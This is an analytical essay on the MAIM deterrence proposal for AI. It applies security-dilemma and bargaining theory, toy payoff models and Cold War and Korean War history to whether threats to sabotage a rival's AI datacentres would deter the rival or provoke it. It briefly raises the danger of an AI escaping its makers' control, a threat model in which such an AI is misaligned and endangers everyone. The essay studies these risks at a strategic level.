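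Secrecy would make A's task harder still. Arnold expects both states to hide their work and perhaps to spread disinformation that makes them look less advanced than they are. If A expects this, signs that B has slowed down will do little to reassure it, because a successful deception would look the same.

Arnold fears that these uncertainties could lead to a "preemptive spiral". B reasons that if A thinks it is close to superintelligence, A will attack and B will lose, so B had better attack first. A can guess that B is thinking this way, which gives A its own reason to attack first. B would have good reason to be frightened, but a weaker reason to attack first, because it could still retaliate after losing its datacentre, and an attack on A's datacentres would not necessarily stop A's hackers. Arnold still believes MAIM could work if states found better things to monitor and agreed clear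 thresholds for action.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

The obvious way for A to make fewer mistakes is to spy more closely. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict who later advised the Biden White House on AI, explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why this can frighten the state A spies on.

Buchanan applied the security dilemma to hacking. States break into one another's networks for offense but also for defense, for instance to find out what a rival's hackers are planning. But an intruder who can read files can often alter or destroy them too, or use the same foothold to gain that ability. A serious cyberattack also takes long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a crisis must break in well beforehand. A defender who discovers an intruder can therefore infer little about its purpose from its methods or timing,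 and has good reason to assume that it is preparing an attack.

Spying on an AI project is especially likely to look like preparation for an attack. Satellites can photograph a datacentre, but they cannot show whether people are still directing the research inside it. To find that out, A would want the kind of internal messages and documents that Anthropic's agents used to estimate how much of the company's research AI was doing. It might also want training logs and code. A saboteur would also want to enter the systems that hold these. Cold War reconnaissance satellites, by contrast, could count missile silos but could not disable the missiles.

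Even the distinction between watching and sabotaging is unclear. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model's weights, the numbers set by training, is arguably sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. So some espionage, the lowest rung on the MAIM ladder, may already count as an attack. Arnold adds that the same spying could help A catch up, and that B may not accept it for the sake of stability.

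But a hostile interpretation need not lead to violence. In February 2024, American security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had established themselves in the networks of power, water and transport companies so that they could cause disruption in a crisis. As far as is publicly known, the United States responded by disrupting the hackers' infrastructure and helping companies remove them from their networks. The agencies had inferred the hackers' purpose partly from their choice of targets, which did not fit ordinary espionage. The choice of target would reveal less about hackers found in an AI laboratory, because both spies and saboteurs would want access to one.

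### A promise the stronger state cannot make binding

There may be a motive for attack even if A sees everything clearly. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement in line with the likely outcome would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is becoming stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

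Suppose A and B must divide something worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and A is in decline. If A fights now, its chance of winning everything for both years is *w*₁. If it waits, its chance of winning a war next year is *w*₂. Fighting costs it *c* in either year. The most B can concede this year is the whole 1, and next year it will concede only what A could get by fighting then. A therefore does better to fight now when

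2*w*₁ − *c* > 1 + max(*w*₂ − *c*, 0).

Let *w*₁ be 0.7 and *c* be 0.1, so that fighting now is worth 1.3. If A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.5 next year, waiting can be worth 1.4, and the two can settle. If it will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth at most 1, and A attacks. B would gladly promise A more next year to avoid the war, but A has no reason to believe the promise.

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that several seemingly different explanations of war all depend on large, rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions along the way that its rival prefers to war.

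An intelligence recursion is supposed to produce such a shift, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act. But B can follow the same argument and expect an attack. Sabotage also demands less of A than war would, which strengthens A's motive. Mueller observes that when an attack demands little of the attacker, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying.

This logic does not show that A would attack B if B complied. A's motive comes from B's growing power, so stopping would remove the motive if it really ended that growth. But B could start again, because it would still have its chips, its researchers and what they had learned. It could not bind itself to stay stopped, just as it could not bind itself to use its power kindly. A might therefore prefer to wreck B's project rather than accept a pause.

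Holding back could also leave B exposed to a different attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A state that had AGI first would be at its strongest relative to other states, and would know that its advantage might not last. If B stopped and A did not, B could end up facing A in that position. Even if war is unlikely, a state can carry out a good deal of sabotage without starting one.

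### Would B face the same danger without the threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong reply here, which is that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race. Commitment problems and poor visibility exist whether or not A announces anything. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". On that view, B should already expect trouble, and Arnold's and Powell's arguments cannot by themselves show that a declared threat would make it worse.

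This is easier to see with Buchanan's argument. Before A announced a policy of sabotage, B's security staff might well take an intrusion for ordinary spying, but afterwards A would have said that it was preparing to disable projects like theirs. The policy would also give A's agencies a reason to enter more of B's systems and stay there, so B would probably find more intruders as well as fear them more.

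Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. This is understandable, because a project that nobody can disable would end the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends. But if B wants only safety and has just heard that a rival may attack its datacentres, it will want to protect them. Under MAIM, the rival could treat that precaution as evidence of aggressive intent, which could start a spiral.

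However, MAIM proposes talks about red lines and an agreed ladder of responses. These could outweigh the harm done by the announcement, but only if A and B had held the talks and agreed on the ladder before anyone found the first intruder.

### What an AI lead could win from a nuclear power

Fearon himself challenges the case more fundamentally, arguing in a 2025 chapter in the RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to free anyone from the fear of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, coming second would be much less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and A would have less reason to attack.

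To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence against them. For the strike to work, the state would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons, and destroy them almost simultaneously. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, let alone make it high. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney similarly expects that an attempt to disable an entire arsenal could leave dozens of warheads usable.

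Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. The other side could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling bombs into the country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear weapon a long way underwater. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect a state that falls behind in AI in a similar way.

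In the example of A and B, nuclear weapons raise the cost of fighting and keep A's bargaining position from collapsing as B grows stronger. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth only 0.9, so A would do better to wait even if it expected to get nothing next year.

This substantially weakens the case for expecting an open attack, since A would have less to fear from B's project and B could answer missiles with nuclear weapons. It matters less for covert sabotage, which requires few resources and which B is unlikely to answer with a nuclear strike. The reasoning also leaves out half of the argument for MAIM, the danger that an AI escapes its makers' control. Nuclear weapons cannot deter such an AI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems acting on their own.

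Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence either. In the same collection, Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than how soon it comes or what it can do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this might attack even if Fearon was right.

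Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks this way now. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly enough to reduce any temptation to attack, though he warns that a single profound threshold could change this. A threat from A to sabotage B's project over an intelligence recursion would signal to B that A believed in such a threshold and was prepared to attack because of it.

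## The case that the reading depends on what each side wants

The argument for MAIM depends on firmness restraining a rival, while the argument against it depends on firmness frightening one. The American political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who both built on Jervis's work, give reasons to think that neither assumption holds in general. In their theories, the effect of a threat depends on what both states want and what each believes about the other. They wrote about arms races rather than AI, so their conclusions should be applied to datacentres with some care.

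### Greed, fear and states that have both

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) distinguished whether a state is greedy from whether it feels safe, which gives four kinds of state. He preferred "not greedy" to the usual term "status quo" because a state can be content with its borders and still start a war to protect itself, so other states may need to deter it too.

| | Feels safe | Feels unsafe |
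|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Has little reason to race or attack. | The target in Jervis's spiral model. Threats make it more dangerous. |
| **Greedy** | The target in Jervis's deterrence model. Firmness restrains it. | Missing from both models. Threats restrain its greed but increase its fear. |

Glaser's main complaint about Jervis's models is that they leave out the state that is both greedy and insecure. Greed and insecurity can have the same source. A government that is bad at examining its own conduct may defend expansion as self-protection and come to believe it, or fail to see that its own aggression created the alliance it now fears.

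Fear is also easy to mistake for greed. Some historians argue that Germany deliberately provoked the First World War. Glaser points out that this would refute the spiral model only if they also showed that insecurity didn't cause Germany's interest in war.

In Glaser's account, the deterrence model assumes that the target is greedy, shares few interests with the defender, understands that the defender is not greedy, sees concessions as weakness, and treats the defender's conduct on one issue as a guide to its resolve on all others. Deterrence theory in general barely covers these conditions. The assumption that the target knows the defender is not greedy is the most awkward for a sabotage threat, because A would be relying on B to understand that A means it no harm while announcing that it might wreck B's most valuable project.

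Suppose B wants superintelligence partly to dominate its region and partly because it fears that A will get there first and disarm it. A's threat makes regional dominance harder to achieve but gives B more reason to protect itself. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that unilateral concessions are always a mistake with a greedy state that feels safe. With a greedy state that feels unsafe, restraint may still be worthwhile, because removing that state's fear can matter more than the military advantage given up. So even good evidence that B is greedy would not show that A should threaten it.

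A could also frighten B on purpose. Glaser mentions that a state might want to increase an adversary's insecurity and then offer to relieve it if the adversary changes course. MAIM resembles this when it combines threats of sabotage with the prospect of inspections and shared benefits. But fear also makes states less willing to compromise, more confrontational in a crisis and more tempted by preventive war. If B does not believe A will relieve the fear, A is left with a more dangerous rival.

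In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) considers the harder case of an insecure adversary. The United States would have to strengthen deterrence without making such a state feel less safe, and might have only bad options. Glaser also warns analysts against sorting countries too rigidly into greedy expansionists and security-seekers. The theory cannot settle whether China's AI programme, or America's, is a bid for dominance or a precaution, which is a factual matter.

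### When the threat is worth making

A has to decide before it knows what kind of state B is. An illustration with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Let D be what A gains by threatening a greedy B, which the threat restrains. Let S be what A loses by threatening a security-seeking B, which the threat frightens into racing. If A thinks the probability that B is greedy is *g*, the threat is worth *g*D − (1 − *g*)S on average, so A does better to make it when

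*g* > S/(S + D).

With D at 6 and S at 4, the dividing line is 0.4. Two of A's officials might accept these values, but one might put the probability that B is greedy at 0.3 and the other at 0.5. They would recommend opposite policies, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

A gains less from threatening a greedy B if the threat would also frighten it. Suppose A still gains 6 by restraining B's greed but loses 4 by increasing its fear. D is then only 2, and the line rises to about 0.67, so A would need to be considerably more confident that B was greedy before threatening it.

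Supporters of a threat may argue that the stakes are too high to take chances, but higher stakes favour a threat only if they raise the harm from a greedy B (D) by a larger factor than the harm from a frightened B (S). If a greedy state's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, D might be 36 instead of 6. The line would then fall to 0.1, and A would threaten B even if B was probably harmless. But a frightened B could also cause a catastrophe by rushing to superintelligence and losing control of it. If S also rises sixfold, to 24, the line returns to 0.4.

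### How careful states come to distrust each other

Jervis noticed that governments often cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is poor logic, because a government that learns nothing about a rival's motives from its weapons should keep the opinion it already had. Assuming the worst can also lead a government to adopt needlessly provocative policies. But if clear-headed leaders would not make this mistake, it is less obvious why they would ever end up in a spiral.

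Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that spirals can occur without the psychological bias that many scholars have blamed for them. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or security-seeking, and each receives private intelligence about the other that is sometimes wrong. Some security-seekers therefore trust their rival while others fear it, and neither state knows how much the other fears it. Each state first decides whether to build arms and then whether to attack. In the version that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security-seekers build arms, but trusting security-seekers don't.

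In this example, whose figures are also invented, B is equally likely to be any of 100 states, of which 20 are greedy, 40 are frightened and 40 are trusting. Before B does anything, A puts the chance that B is greedy at one in five. If B then builds, A can rule out the 40 trusting states. Of the 60 that remain, 20 are greedy, so the chance rises to one in three. A has reasoned correctly, but it is now more suspicious of B even if B is only frightened. If A builds in response, B has the same reason to become more suspicious of A.

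Seeing B build makes A suspicious because some security-seekers would have held back. If all 80 of them were frightened, all 100 states would build, and A would learn nothing from seeing B build.

If A has made no threat and B hardens its project by moving its chips underground, A can reasonably wonder why a developer that felt safe would go to such expense. Once A has openly threatened to sabotage B's datacentres, very few security-seekers would still feel safe, so the same precaution is much weaker evidence of greed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to take hardening together with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intentions. On Kydd's reasoning, most of that confirmation would have to come from the refusal. A government could easily miss this if it forgot how its own threat looked to the other side.

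Knowing that B seeks only security would not entirely reassure A either. Glaser observes that a state that wants only security may still choose war if it is frightened enough, so A would also have to know that B did not fear A. Threatening sabotage gives B a reason to be afraid, and so gives A a new reason to worry about B.

In Kydd's model, however, two security-seekers risk war only if striking first gives an advantage, and AI projects may not offer one. Without that advantage, they may waste money on an arms race and think worse of each other, but neither has a reason to attack.

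In his later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd accepts that enough mistrust can lead to preventive war, but argues that spirals are more often deserved than tragic. A spiral is tragic if both states wanted only security. He does not count the early Cold War as tragic, because a security-minded United States became suspicious of a Soviet Union that might well have been expansionist. His argument gives some support to advocates of firmness, since it suggests that growing distrust is usually a reasonable response to a rival's conduct. But even if tragic spirals are rare, one between states racing to superintelligence could be disastrous.

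### What the target learns from an announcement

B can reason about A in the same way. Suppose, again for illustration, that B sees a 0.3 probability that A will attack whatever B does, and a 0.7 probability that A only wants to deter B and will leave it alone if B stops. A then announces its threat. Whether B should raise or lower the 0.3 depends on which kind of state is more likely to make such an announcement.

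If states set on attack announce threats 90 per cent of the time and true deterrers 60 per cent of the time, the probability that A is set on attack becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69, or about 0.39.

But if attackers prefer surprise and announce threats only 30 per cent of the time, the probability becomes 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. A's words and B's initial opinion of A are the same in both cases, but the announcement alarms B in the first and reassures it in the second.

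If B was expecting an announcement, it can learn from silence as well.

| | B's estimate after a threat | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers announce 90% of the time** | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| **Attackers announce 30% of the time** | 0.18 | 0.43 |

This can change what B does. In the inequality from the first section, *q* was B's estimate of the chance that A would sabotage B's project even if B stopped. With the earlier values, B gains 20 (G) from going on undisturbed and loses 10 (L) from sabotage. If B puts the chance of sabotage at 0.75 if it goes on, it stops only if *q* is below 0.25. Ignoring sabotage by mistake, *q* is B's estimate of the chance that A is set on attack, so B stops when the announcement has lowered it to 0.18 and goes on when the announcement has raised it to 0.39.

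A good argument for the reassuring reading is that a state planning covert sabotage would hurt its own chances by announcing it, because B would search its networks for intruders and might move its chips. This is probably the best answer to critics who expect B to read an open threat as notice of an attack. But a state set on attack might still announce a threat to prepare its own public or to have an excuse ready. B should therefore pay attention to the terms of the threat. A state that wants to deter would want a red line that B could stay behind and be seen to stay behind. A vague line, or one that B has almost crossed, would be more useful to a state looking for a pretext.

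B can also consider whether A had another way to be safe. Glaser argues that an adversary is more likely to infer bad intentions from offensive forces a state didn't need than from those it did. If only sabotage could protect A from B's superintelligence, A would prepare for it even if it wanted nothing more than security, so B should infer less from the preparations. They are stronger evidence of bad intentions if A could have protected itself in a less threatening way.

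The reassuring reading is fragile, though, because a hostile state can easily make the same threat. If targets found open threats reassuring, a state planning an attack would have a reason to make one, to put its victim at ease. Once attackers made open threats as often as deterrers, B would learn nothing from them and its estimate would stay at 0.3. Statements meant to reassure can also fail. Kydd recalls that the Kaiser once told a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that Germany was building its navy against Japan, but the British did not believe him, and relations got worse.

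### Acts that a greedy state would not copy

Kydd's later work examines how a security-seeker can show its motives when words are not enough. His central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model with simple payoffs.

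| | Security-seeker receives | Greedy state receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Both states cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
| **It cheats a state that cooperates** | 1 | 2 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 0 | 0 |
| **It cooperates and the other cheats** | −1 | −1 |

Being cheated hurts greedy and security-seeking states equally, but only a greedy state prefers cheating to cooperation. The two states play twice, and each sees what the other did in the first round before choosing again. If little is at stake in the first round, a greedy state will cooperate so that it can cheat later, when more is at stake. If a great deal is at stake, even a security-seeker will be afraid to cooperate. When the first-round stakes are between these extremes, only security-seekers cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

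To find the range, let *t* be the probability that the other state is a security-seeker, and let *k* be the stakes of the first round as a multiple of those in the second. A greedy state that cooperates in the first round gives up *k*, whatever the other state does, for a chance *t* of deceiving a security-seeker and winning 2 in the second round. It will therefore not cooperate when *k* is above 2*t*. A security-seeker that cooperates gains *k* if the other state is also a security-seeker and loses *k* if it is not, and has a chance *t* of winning 2 in the second round. When *t* is below one half, it will cooperate as long as *k* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

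If *t* is 0.2, the first round must be worth between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second. Kydd concluded that states can find suitable stakes however little they trust each other, and the formula supports this because the range never quite disappears. But it becomes very narrow. If *t* is 0.05, the first round must be worth between 0.10 and 0.11 times as much as the second. No government could value a gesture that precisely. For example, A might offer to withdraw its hackers from B's networks, but neither side could say what fraction of the whole dispute this was worth.

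Kydd's earlier article gives another reason for caution about AI. It concludes that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to refrain from building arms to show good intentions. The state furthest ahead in AI may be the least inclined to show restraint, even though its restraint might reassure others most.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a security-seeker, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Pairs of security-seekers did best when first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were security-seekers, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

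But trust mattered more than Kydd expected. When the odds were one in three, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, so they are a poor substitute for governments. Still, Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and their players knew the exact odds, which A and B would not.

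### Leaders who assume the worst, and motives that change

These theories expect leaders to start with a reasonable estimate and revise it when they learn something, but real leaders may do neither. Scholars known as offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions, so they must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes think this is incoherent advice for a rational state, which should not ignore useful information, but that it may describe many real decision-makers quite well. If B's leaders think this way, it matters little who usually announces threats, because they will expect an attack anyway. The critics of MAIM would then be right about B, whatever A's motives were.

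Distrust can also sustain itself among rational leaders. Yoder and Haynes mention in a footnote that their model always has an outcome in which everyone competes in both rounds, because cooperating makes no sense for a side that is sure the other will compete. They follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, arguing that states with enough trust would not choose it when both could do better. That argument is reasonable for states that trust each other but less convincing for rivals that expect superintelligence to decide their survival.

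Motives can also change. Glaser notes that even a state sure of its adversary's present aims has to worry that the adversary will become greedier, which is another form of the commitment problem. This worry would be especially hard to dismiss with AI, since a government content with its position today might want more once it had the power to take it.

A's threat may also change B's intentions. Glaser argues that foreign policy often affects an adversary by shifting power between its hard-liners and its moderates, without any individual leader changing their mind. After a sabotage threat, B's hard-liners could say they had been right about A. The moderates could answer that B's own recklessness had provoked the threat, but they would probably lose the argument unless A soon rewarded B for holding back. In the first illustration, A should not have threatened B when the probability that B was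 greedy was 0.3. If A did so anyway and the threat helped B's hard-liners into power, that probability might rise to 0.5, which would be high enough to justify a threat.

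## Whether states know how their own threats look

A government that threatens sabotage only to deter may not realise that its target could see the threat as preparation for an attack. If it does realise this, it can allow for the target's fear when interpreting its response. Otherwise it is likely to mistake a frightened response for an aggressive one.

### How a state overlooks the fear it causes

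Butterfield thought that people feel their own fear of a rival vividly but cannot enter into the rival's fear of them. Jervis explained how this can turn two defensive states against each other. In the AI case, the process would go like this:

1. A's leaders prepare to sabotage B's project. They know they would do it only to stop a bid for dominance.
2. They assume that B knows this too, because it seems obvious to them.
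3. B can see the preparations but not the intentions behind them, so it protects its project.
4. A's leaders think B has no reason to fear them, so they conclude that B is protecting the project for some aggressive purpose.
5. They increase the pressure. B considers its own measures plainly defensive, and takes A's reaction to them as proof of A's hostility.

A's leaders make their mistake at the second step, and it leads to their conclusion at the fourth. Kydd's reasoning shows how much damage the mistake can do. In the earlier example of 100 possible states, seeing B build arms raised the chance that B was greedy only to one in three, because frightened states would build too. If A wrongly believed that all 80 harmless states trusted it, A would expect only greedy states to build, so seeing B build would make A certain that B was greedy.

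Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) gives a recent example of the second step. Many Americans find it absurd that Russia could feel threatened by NATO's expansion, because they regard NATO as purely defensive. But NATO's view of itself cannot establish whether Russia's leaders feel threatened.

One possible cause of the mistake is that a government has evidence about itself that its rival lacks. B's leaders were not at the meetings where A's leaders decided to use sabotage only as a last resort. Publishing the minutes might help a little, though B would wonder what A had left out.

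People also tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes research in which Americans knew that a speaker was being paid to argue for a position, yet still assumed that the speaker believed it. An American official with this habit might attribute a Chinese developer's secrecy to the nature of the Chinese government, and an American developer's secrecy to the threat from Chinese spies.

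Abbe reports that East Asian observers consider a wider range of explanations for behaviour, which might give Chinese officials an advantage. But she also cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks that found very few differences. Much of the research on these cultural differences also concerns how individuals judge each other rather than how governments judge rivals. Abbe adds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so any advantage has not made them less suspicious.

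Domestic incentives can lead leaders to ignore a rival's fear even when they understand it. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the security bureaucracies of China and the United States encourage mistrust and hawkish policies. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a former Pentagon official says that officials in both countries stir up nationalist forces they cannot control for personal and political gain. He recommends "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see how one's own actions may frighten others, but doubts that either government's intentions are still purely defensive. More of this sensibility would do little to restrain officials who choose to ignore a fear they already understand.

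Public statements cannot show whether a government has honestly misjudged how its threats look, since a government that knew its rival was frightened might deny it anyway. Private records are better evidence of what the government believed.

### American assurances to China in 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. In a television interview on 10 September, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said it would be "sheer madness" for China to enter the war and described the free nations as China's natural friends against the Soviet Union. By the end of the month, an American-led United Nations force had driven the North Koreans back to around the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two countries, and Washington had decided to unite Korea by force.

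On 3 October, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials mostly took this for a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. On 12 October, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that a full-scale Chinese intervention was unlikely that year. A week later, Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into North Korea. President Truman said on 16 November that the United States had never intended to carry the war into China, but nine days later the Chinese launched a huge offensive.

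China's leaders had reasons to doubt such assurances. In June, Truman had sent the American navy into the Taiwan Strait, which prevented the new communist government from taking Taiwan and finishing its civil war. Now an American army was approaching China's border, and much of the country's heavy industry lay on the other side. Washington saw the danger, and in late September it had told its commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to use only Korean ground troops near the border. MacArthur dropped the restriction on 24 October, so even if China had believed an American assurance, it would have depended on a general who did not keep to it.

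China's entry into the Korean War is an imperfect example of a spiral between two states that wanted only safety. Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), which draws on Chinese documents, argues that Mao was leaning towards intervention before American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and that he wanted to advance revolution at home and in Asia as well as protect China. Mao might have fought even if he had believed every American assurance.

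But American officials still misjudged how the advance would look to China, so they dismissed its warning. A threat to fight for one's security is unconvincing to someone who thinks that security is not in danger. If B warned that it would retaliate against intruders in its AI laboratories, A might dismiss the warning for the same reason.

American strength may have contributed to the misjudgement. Pomeroy (2021) uses the Korean War as one of three examples of how a state's relative power can affect its leaders' emotions, perceptions and behaviour. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that powerful states see more threats. In Cold War records of American foreign policy, a greater sense of American power was correlated with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This is only a correlation, but in an experiment in the United States, rising power also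 led people to perceive more threat than declining power did. The state furthest ahead in AI might therefore be especially quick to see a rival's precautions as threats.

### Reagan's discovery in 1983

By November 1983, the KGB had spent more than two years looking for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In March, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to develop missile defences. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. That month, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

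A week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that his government ought to tell them it had no such intention. In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), he recalled being surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States. He had always thought that American conduct made the country's good intentions clear to anyone, which is the assumption Jervis described. The diary entry is better evidence of honest misjudgement than Acheson's interview, because Reagan was not addressing the public when he wrote it.

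Historians still dispute how close the episode came to war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. But in May 1984 American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that the scare is largely a myth. What Reagan learned does not depend on who is right, since Soviet leaders could fear the United States without mistaking this exercise for an attack.

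Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, though he also faced an election that year. So a leader can discover how his country looks to a rival and change his approach. But Reagan had been president for almost three years before he wrote that diary entry, and A's leaders might not have that long during an intelligence recursion.

Haste may also make the discovery less likely. "Shooting from the Hip", by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer with Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, combined an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of what American officials wrote during the Cold War, and a case study of Reagan. It found that intuitive thinking favoured the deterrence model, while careful thinking tended towards diplomacy and cooperation. If A's leaders had only days to interpret B's conduct, firmness would probably seem more natural to them.

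### Whether imagining the other side's view helps

An obvious remedy is for leaders to consider how they look to their rivals. *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, used parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to test whether people showed the biases behind the security dilemma and whether taking the other country's perspective would reduce them. It found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and an earlier summary of the work describes such thinking as especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

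Perspective-taking changed the policies that people preferred, but often in favour of escalation. According to Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, considering the same action from the adversary's point of view might make one person more conciliatory and another more aggressive, depending on what they already believed about the other country. This makes sense, because someone who already thinks the rival is hostile may imagine it planning to do harm. According to the summary of Quek's research in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

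*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It reanalysed survey and experimental data from China and the United States and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. But nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, especially among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side.

Explaining the security dilemma to people may not help much either. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Bell and Quek surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that might make the other country seem less threatening: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of these appeared to readily ease respondents' sense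 of threat. The last prompt is the most relevant here because it comes closest to reminding people that the other side may be frightened too.

These results might mean that people understand a rival's fear and remain unmoved, or that they try to understand it and fail. Landau-Wells tested the second possibility with 839 people in the United States. She asked half of them why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and had them rate nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer.

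Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from worried people. She then compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers. People who thought the issue equally dangerous did better than chance. Those who saw little danger in it were accurate less often than random guesses, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They had apparently tried, but misunderstood what worried people were thinking. Considering the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy.

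If this carries over to governments, A will have trouble understanding B's fear of sabotage because A does not think its own threat is dangerous. Climate change and immigration are very different from a confrontation over AI. But the participants were guessing about people in their own country, and nobody was trying to deceive them, so A's officials would probably find it harder to judge what B thinks.

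Leaders also differ from survey respondents, though perhaps by less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two differ. In other experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. Discussion among A's national security officials would therefore not necessarily correct the mistake.

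Interviews with diplomats give more reason for hope. Baker (2019) interviewed former American officials for *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation* and argued that key officials had helped to reduce tensions with Iran by learning to empathise with the other side. Former officials have some reason to remember themselves as perceptive, but diplomats can ask their counterparts what worries them, while survey respondents have to imagine it. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", or looking for information that tests one's assumptions about a rival, partly because imagining the rival's view can make matters worse when people already feel threatened.

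Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, one state could fully understand another's fear and still feel unable to withdraw the threat that caused it.

### What a hardened project says about a rival

Jervis's mechanism is directly relevant to a scenario that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, in which a rival hardens its AI project while "shrugging off demands for transparency and negotiations, despite intermediate escalations". They write that states would then have "ample confirmation" of the rival's belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider their next steps.

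Hendrycks and Khoja had already asked readers to suppose that the rival was pursuing superintelligence at all costs. If it was, they are right about its determination, but its conduct confirms only what they assumed. A real government would have to infer its rival's aims from the rival's conduct, which would partly be a response to the government's own threat.

The "intermediate escalations" could also include covert sabotage and cyberattacks, in which case B would be protecting itself against attacks that had already begun.

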